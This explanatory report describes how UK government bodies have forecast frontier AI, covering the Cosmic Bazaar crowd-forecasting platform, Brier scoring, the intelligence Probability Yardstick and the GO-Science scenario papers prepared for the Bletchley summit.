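# How the UK government has forecast the future of frontier AI

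## How does the British government judge what is likely to happen?

Since 2020 British officials have used several methods to forecast the future of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Intelligence staff ran Cosmic Bazaar, a website where civil servants and others estimated the probability of future events. Government scientists wrote scenarios for the world in 2030. Intelligence and cyber security analysts wrote assessments using a fixed set of terms for likelihood, and forecasting groups outside government supplied their own figures. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the state body that tests frontier AI, has measured how fast the models improve and projected those trends forward.

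Ministers want judgements about what is likely to happen because they have to commit money and pass laws before they can know what AI will do. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much ministers have used these judgements, since officials have published only part of the record. The published material includes percentages, phrases such as "highly likely", and stories about 2030. Percentages and phrases can both prove badly wrong, though the size of the error is harder to measure for a phrase, while the stories are not presented as predictions.

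### One question, three kinds of answer

Suppose a health minister asks whether AI will make cyber attacks on British hospitals worse. A forecaster might reply that there is a 30% chance that, before 1 January 2028, NHS England will publicly report an attack in which an AI agent closed an emergency department for at least a day. An intelligence analyst might write that criminals' use of AI is likely to increase the number of attacks on British hospitals over the next two years, and add that confidence in this judgement is moderate. These invented replies illustrate two real kinds of judgement. The first is a probability forecast, which gives a number for a precisely worded event with a deadline. The second is an intelligence assessment, which draws on secret and open information and expresses likelihood in words.

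A scenario writer would give the minister several plausible futures to test plans against, rather than an answer to the question. Each scenario is a coherent account of one such future. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five. In one, Open Frontier, AI progress slows, but people and firms still adopt AI widely, and many of the harms are hard to contain with security measures. The minister's staff could ask whether their hospital plan would work in that world, where attacks are common even though the best models have barely improved. They would then do the same for the other four scenarios, a process officials call stress-testing.

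The Government Office for Science gives no likelihood for any of its five scenarios and expects the real future to mix elements of several, so nobody will be able to mark Open Frontier right or wrong in 2030. The scenario is useful if it helps someone find a weakness in their plan.

### Forecasts that someone can score

To be scorable, a forecast needs a defined event, a deadline and a rule for deciding doubtful cases, so that even opponents can agree afterwards on whether the event happened. One question in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, from an American forecasting site, asked whether the US federal government would enact legislation that "substantively" regulates AI, or authorises its regulation, before 1 January 2026. The date is exact and "enact" leaves little room for dispute, but people could easily dispute whether a law is "substantive" if, for example,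 it only required federal agencies to list the AI systems they use. The question-writer has to settle such cases beforehand, in what forecasters call resolution criteria.

A forecasting question can be so specific that its answer is of little use. *Will "decision making under deep uncertainty" be mentioned in the UK Parliament*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, is about whether anyone will use that phrase there in reference to AI before 2031. A search of the parliamentary record should settle it, but a minister would learn almost nothing about AI from the answer. The page does illustrate crowd forecasting, in which an organiser collects probabilities from many people and combines them. Nineteen forecasters had answered, with a median of 49% and a mean of 40.9%. The crowd's forecast therefore depended partly on how the answers were combined, and the site used the median.

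The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research organisation, makes the same complaint in its policy proposal *Collaborative Intelligence* about larger forecasting tournaments funded by American intelligence agencies. The organisers chose questions that were easy to write and settle over ones more relevant to policy. This difficulty is real for AI in particular, because the events that would matter most, such as people losing control of an AI system, are among the hardest to define, though the Federation has some reason to dwell on the old programme's faults because it wants a new one.

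The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if the event happened and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it did not. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible.

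Squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. Compared with a person who always says 50%, a forecaster who says 80% improves their score by 0.21 when the event happens and worsens it by 0.39 when it doesn't, so it takes nearly two successes to offset one failure. The score also favours honest forecasts. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the average score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *p* equals *q*. For events that happen 80% of the time, saying 80% gives an average score of 0.16, which is better than the 0.1825 from overstating the chance at 95% or the 0.20 from understating it at 60%.

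An average of 0.16 may thus be the best anyone could have managed on hard questions, but it would be poor on easy ones. Forecasting sites often deal with this by comparing people who answered the same questions. INFER, an American site that shared questions on AI and other subjects with Cosmic Bazaar, ranked its forecasters on those questions by a relative Brier score, where lower is again better. The leader scored about −0.15 over six questions, too few to separate skill from luck. Cosmic Bazaar ranked its users by how accurate their predictions were, according to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021). Researchers call people with the best records over many scored questions superforecasters.

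Calibration is how closely the probabilities a forecaster states match how often the events happen. If someone gives 80% to each of fifty events, about forty should happen. If only twenty-five do, the forecaster was overconfident. A single event can never show overconfidence, because an 80% forecast allows for the event not happening one time in five.

Good calibration alone is not very useful. If thirty events out of a hundred happen, a forecaster who said 30% every time is perfectly calibrated but hasn't helped anyone pick out the thirty. Dhami (2018) notes in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis* that researchers can split the Brier score into a part for calibration and a part for discrimination, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Researchers have already done this with intelligence analysts' forecasts.

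### The vocabulary of likelihood

British intelligence assessments seldom contain percentages. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says this is because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. Analysts may also avoid percentages because others could easily use them to test the analysts' performance. Dhami cites work on Canadian analysts who disliked numbers partly for this reason.

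People also mean different things by the same words for likelihood. Mandeep Dhami, a psychologist at Middlesex University, showed 26 analysts from one British intelligence organisation eleven circles, with between 0% and 100% of each shaded black, in steps of ten percentage points. The analysts had to describe in words how likely a spinning pointer was to land on black. Between them they used 160 phrases, and they used "possible" for every value from 10% to 60%.

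The British intelligence community uses the Probability Yardstick to describe how likely something is. The Yardstick is a short list of phrases, each with a range of percentages. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the Cabinet Office post that sets standards for British intelligence analysis, maintains it. The table shows the ranges PHIA has published since March 2025 beside an older scale, which Dhami reproduces from a 2012 guidance note by Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm.

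| Phrase | Yardstick, 2025 | Defence Intelligence, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance ("remote" in 2012) | above 0% to about 5% | below 10% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% | below 10% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% | 15% to 20% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% | 25% to 50% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55% to 75% | 55% to 70% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% | 75% to 85% |
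| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% | above 90% |

The right-hand column shows that some terms used to cover different ranges, so anyone who reads old assessments using the new table could misread them. "Unlikely" used to stop at 20% and now starts at about 25%. "Realistic possibility" used to cover a quarter of the scale.

There are gaps between the bands, so no phrase fits 7%, 22% or 52%. Defence Intelligence's *communicating probability* (2023) explains that the scale is not continuous "to avoid a false impression of accuracy". If the bands touched at 25%, judgements of 24% and 26% would get different words, and a reader might suppose that the analyst could tell them apart.

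Dhami objected that gaps in the 2012 version of the scale could force analysts to distort a judgement to make it fit. This objection still partly applies to the middle of the current scale. An analyst who thinks the chances are exactly even has no phrase for it and must choose between "realistic possibility" and "likely". American intelligence analysts can use "roughly even chance", which covers 45% to 55%. One could defend the British scale as a way of making analysts commit to one side, but readers cannot tell from the published phrase when an analyst thought the odds were even.

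The Yardstick also discourages statements that sound like judgements but commit the analyst to nothing. The UK government's guidance gives the example of saying that if one thing were to occur, another "might happen". Under PHIA's common standards, analysts who use probability language other than the Yardstick's should state and explain what it means.

Analysts separately rate their confidence in each judgement of likelihood as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the information they had, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They can therefore judge an event "highly likely" with low confidence if the evidence points one way but there is little of it, or if the subject is changing very fast, as frontier AI is.

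Readers do not keep the probability and confidence scales separate. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) reports two experiments with 481 and 624 people, among them 41 intelligence analysts. A statement about confidence should widen or narrow the range around an estimate, but in these experiments it had more effect on the estimate itself. When the researchers asked for a best estimate and for upper and lower limits at slightly different moments, about a quarter of the experts and more than half of the others gave inconsistent figures for "likely" and "unlikely". Most people in both groups thought numbers more informative than words, although the experts were about equally split over which they preferred.

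*Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025) directly tested the Yardstick's phrases on 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets. The participants saw a chart linking twelve people to an insurgent group, with a phrase on each link describing how likely that person was to belong to the group. Seven of the phrases came from the Yardstick and an eighth, "roughly even chance", came from the American list. The participants turned each phrase into a percentage, and their instructions did not include the official ranges.

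Participants' readings of "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%. The median was 30%, compared with an official midpoint of 2.5%. It was also three times the median for "highly unlikely", even though that phrase stands for a higher probability on the Yardstick. On average, the highest and lowest readings of a phrase were 64 percentage points apart. When four of the phrases were repeated on the same chart, participants gave the same figure 84% of the time, so each person had a fairly steady meaning in mind and the differences between people were not just guesswork.

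The medians were much closer to the official scale at the upper end. The median for "likely" was 70%, against an official midpoint of 65%, and the median for "highly likely" matched the official 85%. The most awkward result for British practice was for "realistic possibility", which has an official midpoint of 45% but a Dutch median of 60%. Readers may therefore think an event is more likely than not when the analyst means that it is slightly less likely than not.

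The participants were neither native English speakers nor ministers. British officials who work with the Yardstick every week should do better, though probably not perfectly. Dhami and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found it hard to replace their own meaning for a phrase with an official one. None of the 26 British analysts in the earlier study used "realistic possibility", so the phrase does not seem to come naturally to them either.

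A judgement worded as "likely" can be scored, but only approximately. If "likely" is read as 65%, the midpoint of its 55% to 75% band, the judgement earns a Brier score of 0.12 if the event happens and 0.42 if it does not. Across the whole band, the score when the event happens ranges from 0.06 to 0.20. With many such judgements, a checker could instead count whether "likely" events happened between 55% and 75% of the time. The larger obstacle is usually that the rest of the sentence is too vague. A judgement that AI is "likely to increase the impact" of some threat cannot be scored, however exactly "likely" is defined, if it gives no measure of impact and no date.

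### After Iraq

The concern with wording comes largely from an intelligence failure over Iraq. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction under the authority of the Joint Intelligence Committee, the group of senior officials that approves national assessments. After the 2003 invasion nobody found the stockpiles. A committee under Lord Butler examined the intelligence and reported in July 2004 that it was "a serious weakness" that the dossier had not made the Joint Intelligence Committee's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough. Butler's committee also recommended that the intelligence community review how it expressed uncertainty, but did not press for any particular method.

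The UK government's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005) describes the changes the government had made. It created the post of Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis, the original name of PHIA, to advise on analytical methods and careers and to develop training for analysts across government. The head of the staff who drafted national assessments reissued guidance on language. Assessments also gained a box describing how much secret intelligence and other information they were based on, which served part of the purpose that confidence statements serve now.

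PHIA came directly out of the Butler reforms, but the Yardstick's origin is less clear. Defence Intelligence claims to have developed a common yardstick in the early 2000s, possibly before Butler reported. Dhami dates the Defence Intelligence scale to the mid-2000s and says organisations adopted such lists partly because of Iraq. An updated version later spread across the intelligence assessment community.

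### Who writes and who reads

The Joint Intelligence Organisation, in the Cabinet Office, writes assessments for the Prime Minister, the National Security Council and senior policy makers. Its remit includes emerging technology. The Joint Intelligence Committee reviews and endorses the assessments, which outsiders rarely see.

PHIA is part of the same organisation, and its work is mostly for analysts. It maintains the Yardstick and the common standards, heads a profession of more than 1,700 intelligence analysts across government, and also ran Cosmic Bazaar. According to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment*, all members of the profession who do all-source assessment, which combines secret and open material, use the Yardstick in their products.

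The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, assesses cyber threats and advises government, companies and the public on defending against them. It publishes some of its assessments of AI, so company security staff without clearance can read judgements that use the Yardstick's terms.

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) serves the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, currently Dame Angela McLean, and gives ministers scientific advice. Its Foresight team writes the AI scenarios for policy teams in every department. Few people on those policy teams are AI specialists.

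The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) is responsible for AI policy, and its ministers are accountable for the decisions. The department reads other bodies' judgements about what is likely to happen as much as it makes its own.

AISI is part of DSIT and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It tests frontier models, often before release, and uses the results to estimate how quickly their abilities are growing. Ministers, security officials and the companies that build the models read its findings, and it also publishes reports for the public. GO-Science worked with AISI and DSIT on the June 2026 scenarios.

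## What was Cosmic Bazaar, and what did it ask about AI?

Cosmic Bazaar was a forecasting website for British officials. The government launched it in April 2020, and PHIA ran it from the Cabinet Office. Users estimated the percentage chance that future events would happen. In 2023 these events included developments in AI, because PHIA and the American site INFER agreed to ask their users the same questions. The platform has since closed, and most of its users' forecasts seem to have stayed inside government.

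### A tournament for officials

The forecasters in the first year were civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies, according to The Economist. They forecast whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date, how much Arctic sea ice would retreat and how far Covid infection rates would fall. By April 2021 some 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had made more than 10,000 forecasts. The number of forecasts had reached 19,000 by that November, according to *A Roadmap to Implementing Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (Ciocca, Horowitz and Rosen, 2022), a white paper from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. INFER (2023) put the number of forecasters at 2,000 when it announced the joint project in February 2023.

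Each question drew a smaller crowd than one might assume from these totals. About 200 people took part regularly, with 30 to 40 questions open at a time. At ten thousand forecasts a year, each question received roughly two dozen a month, and some of those were probably people updating their earlier forecasts. Activity later picked up, and the next 9,000 forecasts took about seven months.

The government wanted Cosmic Bazaar to improve its intelligence analysis. Arc Digital's *Superforecasters in the Cosmic Bazaar* adds that the site was meant especially for long-range forecasting of events that get less attention because of immediate crises. That aim is hard to combine with a tournament in which users compete to be the most accurate. Nobody can score a forecast about 2030 until 2030, so a meaningful ranking within a year or two requires questions with early deadlines.

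The software probably came from Cultivate Labs, an American company that helped to design and run INFER and wrote the software for an earlier American prediction market. Its chief executive, Adam Siegel, knew the British project well enough to tell the journalist Sasha Ingber that the project's name came up over beers and dinner at an Indian restaurant. Ingber does not specify in *Foreign powers are using prediction markets to support their spies* what Cultivate Labs did for the project.

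American intelligence agencies had been testing such methods for a decade. In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was developing a market in geopolitical events, but it quickly shut the programme down amid controversy over betting on national security. In 2010 the intelligence agencies opened a market on their classified network, where staff traded points instead of money. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) recount in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* that this market collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people before its funding ran out in 2020. Between 2010 and 2015 the agencies' research arm, IARPA, also paid several teams of academics to compete at combining forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It recruited members of the public and taught them to watch for their own biases and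 to start from base rates (how often similar events have happened before). It also put them in teams and gave extra weight to the forecasts of those with the best records, the superforecasters.

In 2020 Dominic Cummings, then an adviser to Boris Johnson, endorsed Tetlock's book and hired a superforecaster to work in Downing Street. This brought Tetlock's method publicity, but it does not show that Cummings was involved in Cosmic Bazaar.

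### From a question to a number

Cosmic Bazaar was a prediction poll, in which people state the probability of an event. In a prediction market, they instead trade a contract that pays, say, $1 if the event happens, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Ciocca and colleagues recommend polls, partly because they are easier to explain and partly because a market can reward clever timing more than being right.

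The organisers began with a question that could be settled later. One such question, which PHIA shared with INFER, was what percentage of road fuel in Britain would be biofuel in 2023. The question page named the official spreadsheet and row that would contain the answer. Even for this simple question, the organisers had to correct the link to the data within days of the project's launch.

Users then gave a probability. They could draw only on public information, which let people without security clearance take part and made the crowd a possible check on secret intelligence. One American official complained to Ciocca and colleagues that coworkers accepted classified information without question. Forecasters were anonymous, so a junior official could contradict a senior one without either knowing. INFER explained that for the joint questions, forecasters on both sites would also write a rationale,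 briefly giving their reasons. A rationale is more useful to an analyst than a probability alone, because it may contain a fact or argument the analyst had missed.

Forecasters on such sites can revise their numbers as news comes in, and good ones do so often. On INFER, later renamed the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the question *Will Google's Quantum AI lab publish 20 or more publications in 2023?* (2022) drew 883 forecasts from 110 people, or about eight each. The average Cosmic Bazaar user made about eight forecasts in the whole first year, across all the questions. Most of its 1,300 forecasters must therefore have been occasional visitors, and the 200 regulars must have made most of the forecasts.

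The site then had to combine the individual forecasts into one. The public descriptions of the platform do not include PHIA's formula, but the choice of formula can change the result. If five people answer 55%, 60%, 70%, 70% and 85%, their mean is 68% and their median is 70%. If the person who said 85% has the best record and counts double, the weighted mean is about 71%.

After the deadline the organisers settled the question and scored everyone who had answered. Users won no money, only a place in the ranking.

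The least documented step is what reached intelligence analysts and in what form. PHIA and INFER planned to watch the joint questions for trends, disagreement between the crowds and early warnings. If a forecast jumps from 20% to 45% in a week, an analyst has reason to look for the cause, whether or not 45% is right. But the official British terms for likelihood would have hidden much of this detail. The current Probability Yardstick, which matches phrases to percentage ranges, labels crowd forecasts of 57%, 68% and 74% all as "likely", so an analyst who saw only the phrase could miss a rise of 17 points.

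### Why averaging helps, and when it fails

The Economist traces the method to Francis Galton, a statistician who in 1907 examined nearly 800 guesses of an ox's weight at a county fair. The median guess was within 1% of the true weight. For probability forecasts, the Brier score shows the benefit most clearly. It is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. The table gives Brier scores for the five forecasters above.

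| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.203 | 0.303 |
| 60% | 0.160 | 0.360 |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| 85% | 0.023 | 0.723 |
| Average of the five scores | 0.113 | 0.473 |
| Crowd's mean forecast, 68% | 0.102 | 0.462 |

The crowd beats its average member by about 0.011 whether or not the event happens. This is no accident of the numbers. Call the outcome *o* (1 or 0), each person's forecast *p* and the mean forecast *c*. Then:

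(*c* − *o*)² = average of (*p* − *o*)² − average of (*p* − *c*)²

The last term is the variance, which measures how spread out the forecasts are. Here they differ from their mean of 68% by 13, 8, 2, 2 and 17 points, and the average squared gap is 0.0106. The variance is the crowd's whole advantage over its average member. It can never be negative, so the mean forecast never scores worse than the average member, but it is zero if everyone gives the same answer.

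The crowd can still do worse than its best member. If the event happens, the person who said 85% easily beats the crowd, and if it doesn't, the person who said 55% does. An organiser who knew in advance whom to trust could ignore the other four forecasts. Past scores give some idea of whom to trust, which is why the Good Judgment Project gave more weight to its superforecasters.

Averaging also doesn't remove an error that everybody shares. Suppose an event's true chance is 40%, but excited press coverage has led people to put it at 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If individual forecasts vary independently around that average, a crowd of *n* people has an expected penalty of 0.20² + 0.15²/*n* on top of the score of a forecaster who knew the true chance. That penalty is 0.0625 for one person, 0.0445 for a crowd of five and 0.0401 for a crowd of 200. The extra 195 people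 remove almost all the remaining penalty from scatter, but the 0.04 from the shared error stays.

Cosmic Bazaar had some protection against this. Ciocca and colleagues argue that its mix of departments and countries probably made the forecasts more accurate, though they acknowledge that nothing about the users' backgrounds had been made public. People from 41 departments can know different things about biofuels or Taiwan and still learn about AI from the same few newspapers, so this diversity may have helped least on the questions about AI.

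### How accurate was it?

No published accuracy figure for Cosmic Bazaar has been found. Ciocca and colleagues use the phrase "amazing results" to describe how widely officials used the site. They also present the platform as showing how accurate such predictions tend to be, but give no score. A ranking of users cannot replace a score, because it shows only how users performed relative to each other. To judge whether the platform improved intelligence analysis, PHIA would have had to compare the crowd's forecasts with those of its analysts on the same questions.

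Americans have tried to make that comparison, with results that are encouraging but open to dispute. Samotin and colleagues report that the classified market's forecasts were more accurate than those in traditional intelligence reports, and that the Good Judgment Project's were more accurate still. Tetlock has put his team's lead over the market at 25% to 30%, although he has an interest in the result. The psychologist David Mandel was more cautious in a 2019 commentary, cited by Ciocca and colleagues, in whose title he calls it "too soon to tell" whether the market beat the reports. Even if it did, the result would not necessarily apply to a British site with different users and questions, and perhaps a different formula.

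### The questions shared with INFER

INFER was a public forecasting site that the University of Maryland ran to support the US government. From February 2023, it and Cosmic Bazaar separately posted the same questions on biofuels, AI and the future of the internet, to compare officials' forecasts with outsiders'. The comparison could have supplied some of the missing evidence on whether the UK government needed a separate platform, since the case for one would have been weaker if outsiders had done as well using public information.

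INFER's announcement names AI as a subject but lists no questions. Its leaderboard for the shared topic gives a rough idea of the project's size. Of the top twenty forecasters, seven had answered six questions, seven had answered just one, and none had answered more than six. There were therefore at least six questions, and only some of them were about AI. INFER closed the topic on 1 January 2024.

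The outcome of the biofuels question is public. Biofuels made up 5.7% of British road fuel in 2020 and 4.9% in 2021. When the question closed, INFER's crowd gave a 1% chance that the 2023 figure would be below 5%. The RAND Forecasting Initiative recorded the figure as 7.5%, so the crowd was right to consider that very unlikely. The British crowd's forecast does not appear beside the American one.

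INFER also asked its users in 2023 whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 to the public before the end of the year. The archived page, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will OpenAI release a fifth generation of its generative pre-trained transformer model*, lacks the label that marks the biofuels question as a collaboration with PHIA. The question may therefore have been INFER's alone, so it is not certain evidence of what British officials forecast. It is still a good example of how such a site wrote questions about AI that it could score. A successor to GPT-4 would count even under another name, but an update such as GPT-4.5 would not. Anyone had to be able to use the model, free or through a subscription. The distinction between a successor and an update was awkward because it depends largely on what a company chooses to call its products.

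INFER's final forecast was 2%, and OpenAI did not release the model that year. The resulting Brier score of 0.0004 is nearly perfect, but it is weak evidence of the crowd's skill because the archive gives the last forecast before a question closed. By late December, a release within days was clearly unlikely. A fairer test would score the crowd's forecast on every day the question was open, including the months when the answer was in doubt.

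Any comparison between the two crowds would need the same care. It would have to use forecasts from the same dates, since a crowd that answers in November knows more than one that answers in March. It would also need far more than six questions. If the gap between the two crowds' scores typically varied by 0.1 from one question to the next, the average gap over six questions would have a standard error of about 0.04, nearly four times the benefit of averaging in the example of five forecasters. The project could have revealed useful disagreements on particular questions, but it could hardly have shown which crowd was better at forecasting AI.

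INFER's pages rank its own users but give no scores for the British side. PHIA also appears never to have published Cosmic Bazaar's full list of questions, the crowd's forecasts on them or any reports it based on those forecasts for analysts. Without these, outsiders cannot judge the accuracy of the numerical forecasts that British officials made about AI in 2023.

### Why analysts use crowd forecasts, or ignore them

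Even an accurate forecast is of no use to a minister if it stays on the website, as mostly happened in the United States. One person whom Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports had ever cited the classified market, which gathered 190,000 forecasts. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include forecasts from the later prediction polls in a finished report.

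To find out why, the researchers interviewed 25 people with experience of producing or using American intelligence, from regional analysts to a National Security Adviser. They asked what would help new forecasting projects continue past the research stage, then sorted the answers under five possible obstacles, often placing an answer under more than one.

Bureaucratic politics came up in 60% of the interviews. No office was responsible for getting forecasts into reports, and using them did nothing for analysts' careers. It might even hurt them, because crowd forecasting gives a junior's opinion as much weight as a senior's, and numerical forecasts leave a record of who was wrong. Decision-makers' lack of interest came up in 56% of the interviews, and ignorance or doubt about the forecasts' accuracy in 48%. One former analyst had assumed that the forecasters were bored colleagues without a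 proper job. Only 8% mentioned that the platforms were hard to use, and another 8% that their methods were opaque.

One interviewee gave a reason for some of the decision-makers' indifference, arguing that most high-stakes choices in foreign policy do not depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%. For some decisions, though, the difference matters. A £10 million precaution that would prevent a £40 million loss is worth taking only if the chance of the loss is above 25%, so it is worth taking at 40% but not at 20%. If the same precaution would prevent a £1 billion loss, it is worth taking at either figure. Someone who wants ministers to read forecasts therefore has to pick questions whose answers could change what ministers do. The Federation of American Scientists recommends involving the officials who will use the forecasts in writing the questions, and it too blames internal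 politics for the failure of earlier American efforts.

Most interviewees who complained of indifference thought one powerful supporter could fix it. If a senior official asked to see the crowd's forecast in each report, analysts would have a reason to include it. Sixty percent of interviewees also favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared analysts would treat this as a formality.

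The study records what 25 people believed about the obstacles, and the researchers found most of these people through earlier forecasting projects or academic contacts. Its low figure for opaque methods may understate that concern. When asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, many people wanted to know how the platform worked and who had taken part. Perhaps they hadn't named this as an obstacle because so few forecasts had ever reached them. The Perry World House white paper also rests on 25 interviews and shares an author, Michael Horowitz, with the study. Some of the same remarks appear in both, so the two should count as largely one body of evidence.

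Cosmic Bazaar avoided some of these problems. It had an owner in PHIA, at the centre of British intelligence assessment. It also kept to unclassified information and let allies in, as many of the American interviewees advised. But taking part was voluntary, and the American experience suggests that having 2,000 willing forecasters does not guarantee that anyone will read their forecasts. PHIA's own rules probably added an obstacle, because British analysts express probability in words such as "likely", and quoting the crowd's percentage meant departing from the normal style of an assessment.

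### Should a government run its own platform?

The strongest argument against using an internal platform to forecast AI is that few of the people who know most about AI work in government. Employees of AI companies know about unreleased models, and independent researchers follow the field full time. Both groups can use public forecasting sites, at little cost to the government. Civil servants who forecast in spare moments, using only public information, have no obvious advantage on questions such as when a company will release its next model.

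Officials know more than outsiders about how government works, so they might be better at forecasting whether Parliament will pass an AI bill by a given date or whether a department will meet a deadline. On a closed site, they can also discuss questions that ministers would not want a foreign government to see. A closed site is also harder to manipulate. Siegel told Ingber that Russia was almost certainly trying to sully Glimt, a Swedish site where the public answers questions from Ukrainian officials.

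A platform like Cosmic Bazaar can also have benefits that would be worth having even if a public crowd were slightly more accurate. People who regularly see their scores learn where they are overconfident, and they may apply that lesson in their ordinary work. The Federation of American Scientists notes that in the early American tournaments, basic training against bias improved forecasts beyond the gain from combining them. A platform can also help identify talented forecasters in unrelated departments. PHIA would still need to show that its users had improved.

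PHIA and INFER ran two forecasting crowds side by side, which was a sensible way to find out what an internal crowd added. It would have been more useful if they had continued for several years and published the scores.

### How Cosmic Bazaar ended

On 23 August 2024 the Cabinet Office invited companies to express interest, by 22 September, in supplying a crowd-forecasting platform. Its notice, *Provision of crowd forecasting services* (2024), asked for an "off-the-shelf", supplier-managed product that would combine numerical forecasts on high-priority questions for analysis and assessment. The notice gave no budget or start date and did not mention Cosmic Bazaar, so the Cabinet Office may have been looking for a replacement, or testing the market before renewing an existing arrangement. A notice at this early stage does not commit a department to buying anything, but this one does show that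 somebody in the Cabinet Office still wanted crowd forecasts more than four years after Cosmic Bazaar's launch.

Ingber has since reported that Cosmic Bazaar ended, without saying when or why. It probably shut down between the start of 2024, when its joint questions with INFER closed, and Donald Trump's second term, when she was writing. The explanations for the closure of the classified market in Washington fit only partly. That market closed after the National Intelligence Council handed it back to IARPA, which did not see running a permanent service as its job, whereas Cosmic Bazaar had a permanent home from the start. It may have lost a senior supporter or its funding, or the Cabinet Office may have failed to agree terms with a supplier, but these are guesses.

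The American half of the joint project has also ended, and INFER's successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, is now only a read-only archive. In 2022, the people Ciocca and colleagues interviewed gave an average 74% chance that the American government would adopt a crowd-forecasting platform within five to ten years. The white paper suggested that Cosmic Bazaar's apparent success was one reason for their optimism. Cosmic Bazaar no longer exists, but the forecast still has time to come true.

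Ingber says Cosmic Bazaar's work may resume through the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute in London. She describes a German arrangement in which the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a think tank, holds workshops where officials discuss a strategic problem, such as the future of NATO's eastern flank, and choose signs to watch for. The think tank then turns those signs into questions on its own forecasting site. The London institute could do the same for British officials and bring in AI researchers from outside government. PHIA would then have to get an outside body's percentages into official assessments, which is likely to be harder than using its own.

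## What did government scientists say about future AI before the Bletchley summit?

In 2023, government scientists at GO-Science wrote a paper for the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park that November. In it, they called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool", at a time when officials on Cosmic Bazaar were estimating the probability of developments in AI. GO-Science reported what experts thought about the arrival of human-level AI and the risk of catastrophe, and gave policy makers five scenarios for 2030 without probabilities.

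### Who wrote the summit papers

The government published the papers on 25 October, about a week before the summit and a day before Rishi Sunak, the Prime Minister, gave a speech on AI. The main one, the UK government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023), is a discussion paper covering what the models of the time could do, why they were improving, and the risks of social harm, misuse and loss of human control. The government named eight outside reviewers, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned of catastrophic harm from AI, but no author. The only sign of which department was responsible is a DSIT email address for requesting an accessible copy, given on the publication page, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023). The government also states on that page that the paper does not represent government policy.

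GO-Science wrote *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*, the UK government's annex on future models. Between April and September 2023, it reviewed published research and consulted over 50 experts, often with what it called "unreasonable deadlines". The 50 people it thanks by name include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks; Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind; and several academics who study the ethics and politics of technology. Seven of the 50 worked for Google DeepMind, one for OpenAI and one for Anthropic. Annex B was an intelligence assessment of the risks from generative AI up to 2025. GO-Science also promised a longer account of its scenarios, which eventually became Annex C.

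### The case against numerical forecasts

GO-Science thought AI was hard to predict partly because outsiders know so little about it. Companies cannot fully explain how their models work, but they may have a fair idea of what their next ones will do. Outsiders have less to go on because training data is kept secret, there are few good tests, and people disagree over how to measure progress.

Some progress was still fairly predictable. Developers had found that models get steadily better at their basic training task, predicting the next word of a text, as computing power and data increase. The discussion paper said that average performance across many different tests also rises fairly smoothly. But nobody could reliably predict which specific skills a larger model would gain, which is what a minister worried about biological weapons would need to know.

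The discussion paper also contains a small forecast of training costs. It starts from a reported cost of $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and assumes that spending triples every year. It concludes that a single training run would cost $150 billion after seven years. Tripling $50 million seven times actually gives about $109 billion. Officials may have used an unrounded growth rate, because growth of 3.14 times a year does give $150 billion. The result is sensitive to the growth rate, and if spending only doubled each year, the cost after seven years would be $6.4 billion.

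GO-Science sets out its objections to quantitative forecasting in a single paragraph of Annex A. It says such forecasts rest on assumptions, may draw on too narrow a group of experts, and often overestimate or underestimate technological progress. They can also leave out important factors, such as regulation, public acceptance and what people might achieve by combining several AI systems. GO-Science says the forecasts work better alongside qualitative insight.

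That last claim is the most damaging one, and it has no footnote. A footnote in the same paragraph cites a study by Kott and Perconti of how accurate 20- to 30-year forecasts of military technology had been, but GO-Science uses it only to show that people often use quantitative forecasting, and does not report its findings. The discussion paper has better support for the claim. It cites an analysis of how accurate AI researchers' predictions in a 2016 survey had been. According to its summary, AI had recently far exceeded experts' predictions in many areas and fallen short of them in others.

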